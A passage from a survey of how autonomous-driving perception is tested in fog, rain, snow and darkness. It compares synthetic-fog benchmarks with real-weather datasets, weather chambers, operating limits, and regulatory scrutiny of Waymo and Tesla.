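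The third experiment added radar to a camera-and-lidar detector. The mAP rose from 76.8 to 77.8 in light fog, from 76.1 to 77.3 in moderate fog and from 65.5 to 66.3 in dense fog. The gain was smallest in dense fog, where it should have been largest if radar were compensating for the other sensors' losses. The simulated radar faces forward and covers fewer than half of the labelled vehicles, which may have limited its benefit. The radar version was also built by training the finished camera-and-lidar detector for longer, so the extra training could explain part of the gain.

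FogDrive's automatic labels are good but incomplete. A vehicle gets a box only if at least five lidar points fall on it, and an audit found that the boxes cover 99 percent of vehicles within about 40 metres but only 88 percent of all vehicles. Panwar and colleagues deliberately left out pedestrians and two-wheelers but plan to add both. The dataset also has no rain or snow, and they call adding these the natural next step.

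### Whether cheap fog still attracts new work

FogDrive suggests that researchers still favour fog because it is easier to simulate. CARLA could have supplied rain as well, but ready-made programs existed for simulating fog in camera and lidar data, and a single visibility figure sets both. Rain would have required several separate models for the cameras and another for the lidar.

Other work now focuses less on fog. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Adaptation based Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested their method on synthetic rain as well as on Foggy Cityscapes, with three intensities of each. *SHIFT* includes rain and night, *Robo3D* includes snow and wet ground, and the 2026 video translators treat fog as one condition among several. Fog's simple optics are no great advantage for a model that learns from footage, and fog may even be at a disadvantage because it is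 harder to film than rain or darkness. Fog remains the easiest choice for tests that need exact labels and a known severity across camera and lidar, so researchers will probably continue to favour it for those tests.

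## The case for testing on roads and in weather chambers

A car could recognise every pedestrian in heavy rain and still skid or get stuck in a flooded street. Labelled images, recorded or generated, cannot reveal either failure because they test only the perception model. Companies that run driverless cars therefore rely largely on their own tests of whole vehicles in bad weather. They keep most of the recordings private and limit where and when the cars carry passengers. On this view, the shortage of foggy images in public datasets matters little for safety, because companies do not use those datasets to decide whether a car goes out in fog.

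### Waymo's preparation for snow

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the American robotaxi company prepares for winter in four steps:

1. Waymo sorts winter weather into types, from a light dusting to a whiteout in the air and from slush to ice on the road. Its cars covered tens of thousands of miles in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra, and the software learns from those drives.
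2. Engineers extend one system for all cities instead of building a separate one for snow. Heating elements and automatic cleaning keep the cameras, lidar and radar clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and bare road, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when the tyres lose grip. Each car shares what it measures with the others in the same city.
3. Waymo tests the system on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. The closed courses are for extreme situations such as sliding on ice, and one of the company's pictures shows a car in a snow chamber. Simulation covers rare events such as snow in New Orleans.
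4. Only then does the company open a service, with rules about the local conditions in which its cars may operate.

These tests cover things that no image dataset can, such as grip and ice on the sensors. The mileage is also large by research standards, roughly three times the distance driven for Seeing Through Fog or more. But it is less than 0.1% of the 100 million driverless miles that Waymo cites as the experience behind its system, so snow is scarce in private data too. Waymo does not give detection scores, the number of labelled snow images or the snowfall rate at which its cars stop, so readers cannot judge how well the cars coped.

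Waymo has since moved into colder cities. Its cars began testing in Denver in September 2025, according to Chuang (2026) in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*. Prentzel (2026) reported in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* that public rides began there on 1 September 2026 for selected users, with others to follow gradually. In October, Waymo began driverless tests in downtown Detroit, according to Kast and Grainer (2026) in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) notes that Tesla's robotaxis had appeared in the city by November.

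Denver's first winter with public passengers has only just begun, so the service there is not yet evidence that the preparation worked. The previous winter, when Waymo was testing, may not have been demanding. Mitchell (2026), in *Reader*, reports a local newspaper reader's complaint that Waymo "didn't get a real winter to test drive". This is weak evidence about the weather, but a company testing on roads does have to wait for snow, just as a team recording a dataset does. Experts cited by Hughes (2026), in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?*, also expect snow to require more training data and time.

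### Operating limits

A company can also keep its cars out of weather they cannot handle. A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which its developers intend it to drive. An ODD might allow driving on city streets by day and night at up to 50 kilometres an hour, but exclude fog with visibility below 200 metres and snow-covered roads.

The international standard ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives companies and regulators a common vocabulary for such limits. It divides them into scenery (such as types of road and junction), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as traffic. Environmental conditions include weather, particles in the air such as fog and dust, and light. The standard does not set a detection score that a car must reach within those limits.

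An ODD is only useful for comparing cars if it defines its terms with numbers. Otherwise, two companies could both allow their cars to drive in "rain" and mean very different weather. American meteorologists usually call rain light up to 2.5 millimetres an hour and heavy above 7.6. Tremblay and colleagues used 5 millimetres an hour for light rain, which would count as moderate on that scale. Their heaviest storm, at 200 millimetres an hour, is about 26 times the threshold for heavy rain.

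Some limits only become clear on the road. In November 2026 Waymo suspended its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Days later, on 23 November, it paused service again before the storms forecast for Thanksgiving week (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). The company's reasons for the second pause included forecasts of severe rain, unusually high tides and official safety warnings (KJLH, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

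The usual public tests would probably not have revealed the first failure beforehand, because Cityscapes and ACDC score a model on 19 classes that do not include standing water. A model that labelled a flooded street "road" would probably be scored as correct. The second pause kept the cars out of danger, but it also means Waymo will gain no experience carrying passengers in that storm.

Regulators can also narrow an ODD. Waymo took its cars off all American freeways in November after California banned them from its freeways, according to KOA's *Waymo Pulls Vehicles From All U.S. Freeways* (2026). California acted because of incidents involving construction zones and highway patrol vehicles, not because of weather.

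### Tesla's night hours

Tesla limits the hours its robotaxis operate in Austin. Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that the service ran until midnight when it opened in June 2025, and that Tesla later cut this to 10 p.m. In October 2026 the company extended it to 11 p.m. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

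In early October, the sun sets in Austin at about 7:15 p.m., so the cars still drive in the dark for almost four hours before closing time. The limit on hours reduces the number of night trips and perhaps avoids the hours when Tesla expects more animals on the road, but it does not restrict driving by light level, as an operational design domain (ODD) could.

Musk's example supports the case for testing on roads. BDD100K's ten object classes do not include animals, so a detector could get a perfect score on the dataset's night images and still miss every cat. Tesla presumably learned about the problem from its own driving or testing. Potter also quotes Musk's claim that cameras "can see very well in the dark" when software uses the sensor's photon count. That claim is hard to reconcile with the early closing time.

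### The American investigation of poor visibility

Tesla also sells a driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) (FSD), which steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating how FSD behaves when its cameras have poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records the agency's decision in March 2026 to upgrade the case to an engineering analysis. TTNews, a transport news site, noted that this step could lead to a recall. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to Potter, the investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles.

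The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver properly. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the conditions impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. ACDC's uncertainty-aware score measures a related ability, identifying which parts of an image are unreadable. It doesn't measure whether a driver gets a warning in time to brake, which requires testing the whole car with a driver in it.

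Tesla began updating its detection of poor visibility in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. Although Tesla has millions of cars on the road, it told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

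In July 2026 the regulator asked for much more detail. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requires Tesla to provide, among other things:

- the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the visibility or fog density where known
- the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in the training, validation and test data for two versions of its visibility failsafe
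- the failsafe's counts of true and false positives and negatives
- the time between recognising poor visibility, alerting the driver and switching off

To judge a system after crashes on real roads, the regulator wants to know how many labelled examples of fog its developers had and how the system scored on them. A good public weather test would report much of this information, so the request weakens the claim that safety is decided outside labelled datasets.

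The investigation focuses on fog, glare and dust because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as something the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness. Darkness, however, usually harms camera models more than those conditions do. In its letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode but not by weather, so even a complete answer would not tell outsiders how far the cars had driven in fog, which they would need to calculate a crash rate.

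Tesla has advertised few weather limits for FSD. The letter quotes a company post saying the system "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by Musk saying it "can operate in all conditions". It asks whether these statements match what the system can do. A driver who believed them would have little reason to expect a failure in fog.

### What outsiders can check

Critics of private testing object that nobody outside the company can compare or verify the results. Waymo and Tesla do not publish scores on a common set of snowy or foggy drives, so a buyer, passenger or city official cannot tell which car performs better in such weather. Researchers also cannot check the tests for mistakes the way Sakaridis and colleagues checked BDD100K, where they found severe errors in most of the night labels.

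Public crash records only partly make up for this. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further deaths in federal filings, but redactions in those records limit what the public can learn from them. Tesla's answers to the regulator, due by 12 August 2026, could also be redacted. Under the rules in NHTSA's letter, a company can claim that information is confidential and submit a second, redacted version for the public, so the regulator could be the only one to receive the counts of foggy examples.

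Waymo says it opens a service only after the system has passed its internal safety framework, and that riders can trust it to be ready by then. The company has a strong incentive to be careful, since failures happen in public and it can lose its permission to drive. But outsiders still have to accept the result of a test they cannot see, and that result doesn't help them compare one company's cars with another's. The regulator's powers are a better safeguard, because NHTSA can demand internal test results under threat of fines of up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. However, NHTSA began its investigation of FSD only after crashes had occurred.

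### Fog and rain chambers

A weather chamber makes it possible to run a physical test that others can repeat. It is a closed hall in which nozzles spray fine droplets for fog or larger drops for rain. Operators can measure fog by sending a beam of light over a known distance and recording the share t that arrives. The equations for camera fog then give

visibility = 2.996 · path length / −ln(t)

If 55 percent of the light arrives after 10 metres, −ln(t) is 0.6 and the visibility is 50 metres. The chamber's operators can add droplets or let some settle until they get the visibility they want. A team on a road could take the same measurement but could not control the fog, which might be thicker 100 metres ahead.

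The chamber part of Seeing Through Fog has 1,500 samples. A companion dataset, the Pixel Accurate Depth Benchmark, tests how well programs estimate distance. According to Princeton University, its makers built four scenes: a pedestrian zone, a residential area, a construction site and a highway. They recorded each one in day and night lighting, in clear air, light rain, heavy rain and 17 densities of fog, with visibility rising from 20 to 100 metres in steps of 5. Ten samples of every combination make

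4 scenes × 2 lighting conditions × 20 weather settings × 10 samples = 1,600 samples

Of these, 1,360 show fog. A tester can use them to find, to within 5 metres, the visibility at which a program starts to fail, which is impossible with ACDC's fog images. All 17 densities are thicker than the fog in the usual version of Foggy Cityscapes, where visibility is about 150 metres.

A newer benchmark from the fog chamber of JARI, the Japan Automobile Research Institute, extends such tests to distances of 200 metres in clear, foggy and rainy conditions. It uses several kinds of camera and a long-range lidar, and a surveying laser scanner provided a digital copy of the hall accurate to the millimetre. Because nothing in the hall moves, one scan made in clear air gives the correct distances for every density of fog. Computed fog shares this advantage, but the chamber records how sensors react to real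 droplets.

Chamber recordings have limited variety because everything has to fit inside the hall, someone has to arrange it by hand, and the operators then repeat the same scene at each setting. In the Pixel Accurate Depth Benchmark, each of the four scenes appears in 400 samples, so a program that gets the distance to one parked car wrong may repeat the mistake hundreds of times. Another collection on Princeton University's list, ScatterNeRF, has 903 chamber images but only two densities of fog. Most of these collections also measure distance, and a good distance estimate does not mean a detector would recognise a pedestrian.

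Lidar performance depends on droplet size as well as visibility. If a chamber's nozzles produce droplets of a different size from those in natural fog, a lidar could perform better or worse in the chamber than on a road with the same visibility. Operators would need to measure both before using a chamber result at 50 metres' visibility to predict performance on a highway at the same visibility.

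## Whether results in generated weather hold in real weather

Researchers use generated weather to train models, to choose between them, and to estimate how often a model will fail on the road. Generated images are good enough for training if a model learns something useful from them. For choosing between models, the models must rank in the same order on generated weather as on real weather. For estimating failures, a model's scores on the two must match. A generator could therefore be good enough for training but still produce misleading test results. The most direct comparisons with real weather concern fog in camera images.

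### Training on computed fog

In 2017 Sakaridis and colleagues tested whether training on their computed fog helped a network in real fog. Dilation10, a segmentation network trained on clear Cityscapes images, had an mIoU of 34.9 on the 101 real images of Foggy Driving. After they fine-tuned it on 498 Cityscapes images with computed fog at a visibility of 300 metres, its mIoU rose to 37.8. Over the ten most common classes, it rose from 52.4 to 57.4.

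The gain depended on the learning rate, which sets how much a network changes at each training step. The score of 37.8 came from a rate that fell gradually. With a constant rate, the fine-tuned network scored 34.4, slightly below where it started. Some of the improvement may also come from fine-tuning on smaller image crops. Dilation10 was originally trained on crops 1,396 pixels wide, but because memory was limited, the researchers fine-tuned it on crops of 756 pixels and tested it on crops of 700.

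The best evidence that the fog itself helped is that scores were higher when the fog was simulated more carefully. A cruder version, which filled holes in the depth maps with the nearest available value, scored 36.2, compared with 37.8 for the full method. At the constant learning rate, the scores were 32.9 and 34.4.

The researchers repeated the test with RefineNet, a newer network. Fine-tuning on the same 498 images raised its score from 44.3 to 46.3, and adding the 20,000 foggy images with machine-made labels raised it to 49.7. In the detection test on the 33 finely labelled images, fine-tuning on light fog raised the average precision for cars from 30.5 to 35.3 but left it at 10.3 for people.

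Dai and colleagues also found that computed fog alone improved RefineNet on three small sets of real fog, but they got their best results by adding unlabelled real images. They first trained a model on light computed fog and used it to label real images of light fog. They then trained the next model on those labels and on denser computed fog, and the process can be repeated. On the 40 dense-fog images of Foggy Zurich, the score rose from 34.6 to 46.8. The unlabelled images came from the same camera and city as the test images, which probably helped. But the score also rose from 35.8 to 43.0 on the dense part of Foggy Driving, whose images came from other cameras.

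ACDC provided a larger test in 2021, with 500 real foggy images. A model trained on Foggy Cityscapes scored 45.6 on them, while RefineNet trained only on clear Cityscapes images scored 46.4, so training on simulated fog appeared to bring no benefit.

That reading assumes that both models use the same network. ACDC's results table lists the fog-trained model only as SFSU, a 2017 method that its creators had applied to both Dilation10 and RefineNet. If the model is a RefineNet, fog training lowered its score by 0.8 points. If it is a Dilation10, the table lacks the clear-trained version needed for a fair comparison. Dilation10 had trailed RefineNet by more than 9 points on Foggy Driving, so a Dilation10 scoring within a point of RefineNet on ACDC would suggest that fog training helped considerably.

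RefineNet seems more likely, because the two models' scores differ by less than 2 points in each of ACDC's four conditions. In that case, the gain on Foggy Driving did not reappear on a test set five times as large. The model that Dai and colleagues had trained with unlabelled images of real fog scored 51.2 on the same ACDC images. This advantage, too, may come partly from the camera, since the fog images in both Foggy Zurich and ACDC were taken with a GoPro Hero 5 mounted behind the windshield.

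### Clear2Fog

These studies used little computed fog by current standards. Mohamed and Huang (2026) used far more in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*. Their generator, Clear2Fog, applies the usual fog equation but estimates depth from a single photograph and keeps the fog a neutral grey. They trained the detector Faster R-CNN on about 270,000 clear daytime images from Waymo Open, on the same images with fog at a visibility of 150 metres, and on a mix of five visibilities from 50 to 300 metres.

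They tested the detectors on other Waymo images, with and without generated fog, and on 1,140 real foggy images from Seeing Through Fog. The table gives the mAP out of 100, averaged over three training runs:

| Training images | Clear | Generated fog, 150 m | Generated fog, 50–300 m | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 33.5 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Fog at 150 m | 29.3 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 6.3 |
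| Mixed fog | 30.8 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 5.9 |

Training on fog raised scores by about 6 points in generated fog but slightly lowered them in real fog. A detector trained on Multifog KITTI, an older set of foggy images made from KITTI, scored 6.0 in real fog, the same as one trained on the clear originals. All the real-fog scores are so low that the small differences between them may not hold for a better detector, but they show no sign of the large benefit seen in generated fog.

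Mohamed and Huang then used generated fog as preparation, or pretraining, before training on real fog. They split the real images by scene, with about 70 percent for training and 15 percent for testing. A detector without this preparation scored 25.5 on the test images. The others scored as follows:

| Pretraining images | Default learning rate | Ten times the default |
|---|---|---|
| Clear2Fog, 150 m | 24.5 | 25.7 |
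| Clear2Fog, mixed | 24.9 | 26.1 |
| Multifog KITTI | 23.6 | 26.7 |

At the default learning rate, pretraining on generated fog made the detector perform worse. Mohamed and Huang suggest that the rate was too low for the detector to adapt enough to real fog. At ten times that rate, every pretrained version beat the baseline. The gain they highlight, almost 1.2 points, came from pretraining on Multifog KITTI, a rival dataset with fewer than 7,500 images.

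Even this gain is doubtful. The researchers compared learning rates on the test images, which favours lucky results, and then compared the best scores with the baseline's score at the default rate. They also did not test a detector pretrained on clear Waymo images and then trained on real fog, so the gain could come entirely from seeing more cars and pedestrians rather than from the generated fog.

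More realistic fog does not necessarily train a better detector. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of foggy images made from 20 KITTI scenes. The participants judged Clear2Fog's version more realistic than Multifog KITTI's 93 percent of the time. For the detection test, Mohamed and Huang gave both methods the same depth estimates, so that only the brightness and colour of the fog differed. Detectors pretrained on Clear2Fog's mixed fog and then trained further on real fog scored 27.2, while those pretrained on fog from Multifog KITTI's method scored 27.9, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

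In 2017, better fog gave better scores because the depth maps, which determine where the fog is thick, had been repaired. Detectors may be sensitive to misplaced fog but largely unaffected by its tint, while people notice both. This could explain why the 2017 result seems to conflict with the one above.

Clear2Fog also generates fog for lidar, but these detection tests used only camera images and provide no evidence about lidar. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) cites a study by Volk and colleagues that added synthetic rain to a detector's training images and reported better performance in real rain. Overall, generated weather can help in training, but in fog the benefit is small and unreliable unless real foggy images are added.

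### Choosing between models

Michaelis and colleagues, in a paper subtitled "Autonomous Driving when Winter is Coming", asked whether a detector's performance on artificially corrupted images predicts its performance in real weather. They applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to Cityscapes images at five severities. They then compared Faster R-CNN detectors trained on ordinary images, on "stylised" images, and on both. Stylising replaces an image's textures with those of a random painting but keeps the shapes, so that the detector relies less on texture.

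For real weather, they repeated the training on BDD100K's clear or daytime images and tested on its rain, snow and night images. The scores are on the strict version of mAP:

| Test images | Ordinary | Stylised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear | 36.4 | 28.5 | 36.3 |
| Cityscapes, 15 corruptions | 12.2 | 14.7 | 17.2 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, 600 m | 30.2 | 26.2 | 32.2 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, 300 m | 25.1 | 24.7 | 29.9 |
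| Foggy Cityscapes, 150 m | 18.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| BDD100K, clear | 27.8 | 20.9 | 27.7 |
| BDD100K, real rain | 27.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 |
| BDD100K, real snow | 23.6 | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, day | 30.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| BDD100K, real night | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.5 |

Training on both ordinary and stylised images gave the best results in every artificial and every real adverse condition. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that their benchmark predicts performance under natural distortions, and it did correctly predict that combined training would do best. But training on stylised images alone beat training on ordinary images alone under the artificial corruptions and did worse in real rain, snow and night, so a developer using the benchmark to choose between those two would have picked the worse one for real conditions.

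The severity of the artificial test seems to explain the reversal. With ordinary training, the detector kept 83 percent of its clear-image score in the lightest computed fog and 85 percent in real snow. It kept 69 percent in the middle fog and 72 percent on real night images. The three kinds of training ranked in the same order in all four tests. Stylised training beat ordinary training only in the thickest fog and under the corruptions, where the detector with ordinary training lost about half of its score or more. An artificial test may therefore rank models correctly when it is about as hard as the real condition. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one detector and three kinds of training.

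Clear2Fog's results are less encouraging. The detector trained on clear weather came last by a wide margin in both tests in generated fog, but first in real fog. In the generated tests, training on mixed fog densities worked as well as or better than training on a single density. Mohamed and Huang found that mixed fog with 75 percent of the data did about as well as a single density with 100 percent, and conclude that varying the fog reduces the data needed. But the detector trained on mixed fog did worst in real fog. FogDrive's similar advice to train on several densities is also based on tests in generated fog.

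One likely reason is that the same program generated the training and test fog. A detector can learn the peculiarities of that program's fog and score higher on the test as a result. The detector trained on clear weather has no such advantage, so generated tests are especially risky for deciding whether to train on generated weather. They are fairer when none of the models being compared has trained on fog from the test's generator.

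### Foggy Cityscapes as a test

These results matter for Foggy Cityscapes, the usual benchmark for adapting detectors to fog. Judging by detectors' scores, it is a fairly hard test. Michaelis and colleagues' ordinary detector lost almost half of its clear-weather score at the benchmark's standard fog density, while three of the five detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested lost nothing in ACDC's real fog. The labels in Foggy Cityscapes may add to the difficulty, because they still mark objects that the generated fog has hidden. In Foggy Zurich, by contrast, Dai and colleagues left pixels unlabelled where fog made the class uncertain, and ignored them in scoring.

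The benchmark is also easier because only the weather changes and the fog follows a simple equation exactly, while real fog is patchy. The equation also leaves out condensation on the lens. When Dai and colleagues mounted a camera outside the car, droplets condensed on the lens soon after the car moved off and blurred the picture. They moved the camera behind the windshield to avoid this, but a self-driving car with exposed cameras would have to cope with it.

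A dehazing method can benefit from fog that obeys the equation. Dark Channel Prior, for example, estimates the equation's terms and reverses it. In FogDrive's generated fog, it raised the score of a detector trained on clear-weather images at every density, but on the real images of Foggy Driving, it lowered the mIoU of Dilation10, also trained on clear-weather images, from 34.9 to 29.9. The two tests differ in task and fog density, so they are not a controlled comparison. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that real fog may violate the equation's assumption that fog is uniform. They also point out that dehazing depends on how the camera processed each image's brightness, which was unknown for these photographs.

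Seven adaptation methods had limited success when Sakaridis and colleagues tested them on ACDC's real fog. The unadapted segmentation model scored 33.5, and five methods improved on it. The best reached 39.5, closing about a third of the gap to the 52.2 scored by a model trained on ACDC's labelled foggy images. The results leave room to measure progress on real fog, but they do not show how methods designed for fog would perform, because all seven were general.

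Some researchers already test detectors this way. *Instance-Warp* (Zheng, Ghosh and Narasimhan, 2024) adapted a detector from clear BDD100K images to real foggy images from the DENSE dataset. The method enlarges the objects in the labelled training images and shrinks the background. It raised the mAP at the 0.5 threshold from 45.0 to 51.1. On the strict version of the score, large objects rose from 35.5 to 45.2, medium ones fell from 15.4 to 14.5, and small ones stayed at zero. The overall gain therefore came from large objects, which are usually the nearest, and the method did not improve detection of the distant objects that fog hides first.

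A higher score on Foggy Cityscapes is weak evidence of better detection in real fog, so a paper that claims robustness to fog should include a test on real images.

### Estimating failures on the road

Generated weather is least reliable for predicting how large a failure will be. Mohamed and Huang's detector, trained on clear-weather data, scored 26.4 in generated fog at 150 metres, about four times its score of 6.5 in real fog.

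Most of that error probably has little to do with fog. After training on roughly 800 real foggy images from Seeing Through Fog, the same kind of detector scored 25.5 on held-out images from that dataset, so the fog was not hiding most of the objects. The detector trained on clear weather was also tested on images from a different camera and different roads, with labels drawn by other people. A test that changes only the weather omits these differences, so it poorly predicts a detector's score on a new dataset.

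Tests on generated images can also underestimate how well a detector works in real weather. The corruptions reduced Michaelis and colleagues' detector to 33 percent of its clear score, but it kept 99 percent in BDD100K's rain. The researchers explain that images tagged as rainy often show only a wet road. The benchmark greatly overstated the loss on those images, but they are not a fair sample of heavy rain. Both the predicted and the real results depend on the severity of the weather, which BDD100K does not record.

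To check whether a score computed for fog with 100 metres of visibility is right, a tester would need real images with measured visibility. Without them, a tester can estimate fog density from the image. Dai and colleagues trained a network to do this using only computed fog, then asked people which of two real images was foggier. On about 10,400 pairs, the network agreed with them 89 percent of the time. Training on computed fog was therefore enough for the network to rank real images roughly by density, but the pairs excluded images of similar density, and a ranking does not give visibility in metres.

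Existing recordings allow better checks. Seeing Through Fog contains both clear and foggy images, so a tester could add fog to the clear images and compare the scores with those from the real foggy images, which used the same cameras and labelling rules. Its fog-chamber recordings could provide a stricter comparison. If the scores agreed at each density, testers could use generated fog to predict detection scores for that camera. Estimating a failure rate for actual driving would also require data on how often cars encounter each density of fog, which no generator can supply.

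## Whether robustness to one condition carries over to others

The bias towards fog matters because robustness to fog carries over only partly to rain, snow and darkness. On real images, training in fog helps in the other conditions, but much less than training in the right condition. Fog scores are also a poor guide to scores in the other conditions, especially at night.

### ACDC's cross-test

In 2021 Sakaridis and colleagues trained the segmentation network DeepLabv3+ separately on each of ACDC's four conditions, using 400 labelled images each time, and scored every version on all four. They also scored a version trained only on clear Cityscapes images. The table gives the mIoU:

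| Training images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (Cityscapes) | 45.7 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 25.0 |
| Fog | 68.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 | 40.7 |
| Rain | 65.2 | 73.5 | 63.5 | 46.0 |
| Snow | 59.2 | 69.3 | 70.5 | 38.0 |
| Night | 58.5 | 55.6 | 49.6 | 59.2 |

Training on fog raised the score by 15.7 points at night, 13.5 in rain and 17.1 in snow. Training on the matching condition raised it by 34.2, 23.5 and 28.5 points, respectively. Fog training therefore produced 46 percent of the gain from matched training at night, 57 percent in rain and 60 percent in snow.

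Some of that gain comes from removing the change of camera and country between training and test images, which training on ACDC also does. That change alone lowered an older network's score on ACDC's clear images by almost 11 points. If DeepLabv3+ lost the same amount, learning from fog itself would account for only about 5 points of the gain at night, 3 in rain and 6 in snow.

The subtraction is rough, because night training raised the score in rain by only 5.6 points, less than the supposed effect of camera and country. The camera's position may explain this. Only the three daytime conditions were filmed through the windshield, which could make their images more alike to a network than the weather alone would.

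Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that what a network learns at night generalises better to fog, rain and snow than what it learns in those conditions generalises to night. The night-trained version averaged 54.6 in fog, rain and snow, while the versions trained on those conditions averaged only 41.6 at night. But night images are harder for every version, including the one trained on clear images. The advantage reverses when measured as improvement over that clear-trained version, because night training added an average of 8.7 points in the other conditions, while training on the other conditions added 16.6 points at night.

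Among the versions trained on a different condition from the one tested, the rain-trained version did best in fog, at night and in snow. This suggests that rain would have been a better choice than fog for researchers who could study only one condition, though the evidence comes from only one network.

Training on all four conditions together did little harm and sometimes helped. HRNet gained from 2.1 points at night to 6.1 in snow compared with versions trained on one condition, while DeepLabv3+ gained at most 1.7 and lost 0.9 in snow. The combined training set was four times as large, so the gains may come from the extra images rather than from their variety.

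In *LiDSeg*, Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with networks small enough to run in real time on a car's computer. Combined training raised the networks' night scores by up to 12 points. They also report strong transfer among fog, rain and snow.

Their results give some support to studying fog first. Before each network is trained on ACDC's labels, part of it learns to remove the computed fog from Foggy Cityscapes images. When the researchers left out this task, one network's score on ACDC fell from 73.6 to 67.0. Training on computed fog therefore seems to have helped, even though three-quarters of the test images show other conditions. However, the two scores pool all four conditions, so much of the gain could have come from the foggy images.

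### Models adapted to night, tested in fog

Sakaridis and colleagues also tested models adapted to a single condition before ACDC existed. GCMA, adapted to night with images from Dark Zurich, scored 52.4 on ACDC's real fog images, compared with 51.2 for CMAda, a fog specialist trained partly on real fog. GCMA also scored higher than CMAda in rain (58.0 to 53.4) and snow (53.8 to 47.6).

A night specialist can therefore match a fog specialist in fog, but not all do. MGCDA, adapted with the same Dark Zurich images, scored 45.9 in fog, slightly below the 46.4 of a RefineNet trained only on clear Cityscapes images. Whether the benefit carries over seems to depend on the adaptation method as well as the condition. Dark Zurich and ACDC also come from the same country, so weather alone does not explain even GCMA's success.

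### One condition at a time with the same camera

A fairer cross-test gives every model clear images from ACDC's own camera and then adds one adverse condition. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, did this at the car-parts supplier Bosch with EVA-02, a detector pretrained on everyday photographs. The table gives the strict average precision on ACDC's validation images:

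| Added to clear ACDC images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 44.6 | 31.9 | 21.8 | 39.8 |
| Rain | 51.1 | 35.9 | 21.5 | 41.0 |
| Night | 46.2 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 37.4 |
| Snow | 51.4 | 34.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 |
| All four | 53.0 | 36.1 | 25.6 | 47.0 |

On night images, the detectors trained on daytime fog, rain or snow scored within 0.3 points of each other and about 3 points below the detector trained on night images. The comparison did not include a detector trained only on clear images, so it cannot show whether training on daytime fog, rain or snow helped at night.

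Oddly, adding fog images produced the lowest score in the fog column. This doesn't show that foggy images are useless for learning about fog, because ACDC has only 100 foggy validation images. Mahin and colleagues counted just 23 buses in 490 of ACDC's foggy images, which suggests about five per 100, so finding or missing one bus can move the average over all classes.

### Why the failures differ

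The main problem in fog is that distant objects, which are already small in the image, lose contrast. ACDC reports class scores for versions of DeepLabv3+ that were each trained and tested on a single condition, and bicycles scored 40.1 in fog, compared with 66.1 in rain and 69.4 in snow. A network can partly compensate by learning to use faint contrast.

Contrast on a snowy street may be strong but misleading, so faint contrast is not the main problem there. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) reproduces an ACDC photograph in which tyres have worn dark paths into white snow, so some of the strongest edges lie within the road instead of along its border. Road and sidewalk look alike under snow, and both had their lowest scores in that condition. A network has to use the layout of the street to tell them apart, and training on fog does little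 to teach it to do so.

Darkness removes information that is plentiful by day in any weather. The score for sky was at least 97.6 in fog, rain and snow, but 84.2 at night, when the sky can be as dark as the buildings below it. The score for vegetation fell from between 87.7 and 94.2 in the daytime conditions to 76.1 at night. Fog hardly affects these large surfaces, so a test in fog does not reveal that a model will confuse them at night.

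Leta and colleagues subtracted degraded images from clear ones and measured how similar the changes were across an image's channels (its separate layers of values, such as red, green and blue). The correlation was above 0.8 for fog, rain and snow but only about 0.5 for night. They explain that scattering in daylight affects the channels in much the same way, while night images combine uneven artificial light with sensor noise. This fits the cross-tests, in which night also differs from the other three conditions.

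Real weather also combines these effects. For each of its KITTI scenes, *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* generates ten images with one effect, such as fog or low light, and 92 with two or three. A model that works in fog and in darkness separately might still fail in fog at night, where headlights light up the droplets.

### Fog scores as a guide to other scores

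Sakaridis and colleagues tested five segmentation networks trained only on clear Cityscapes images. DeepLabv2 had the lowest score in fog, at 33.5, and the highest at night, at 30.1. A developer who chose a network for all conditions by its fog score would have rejected the best one at night.

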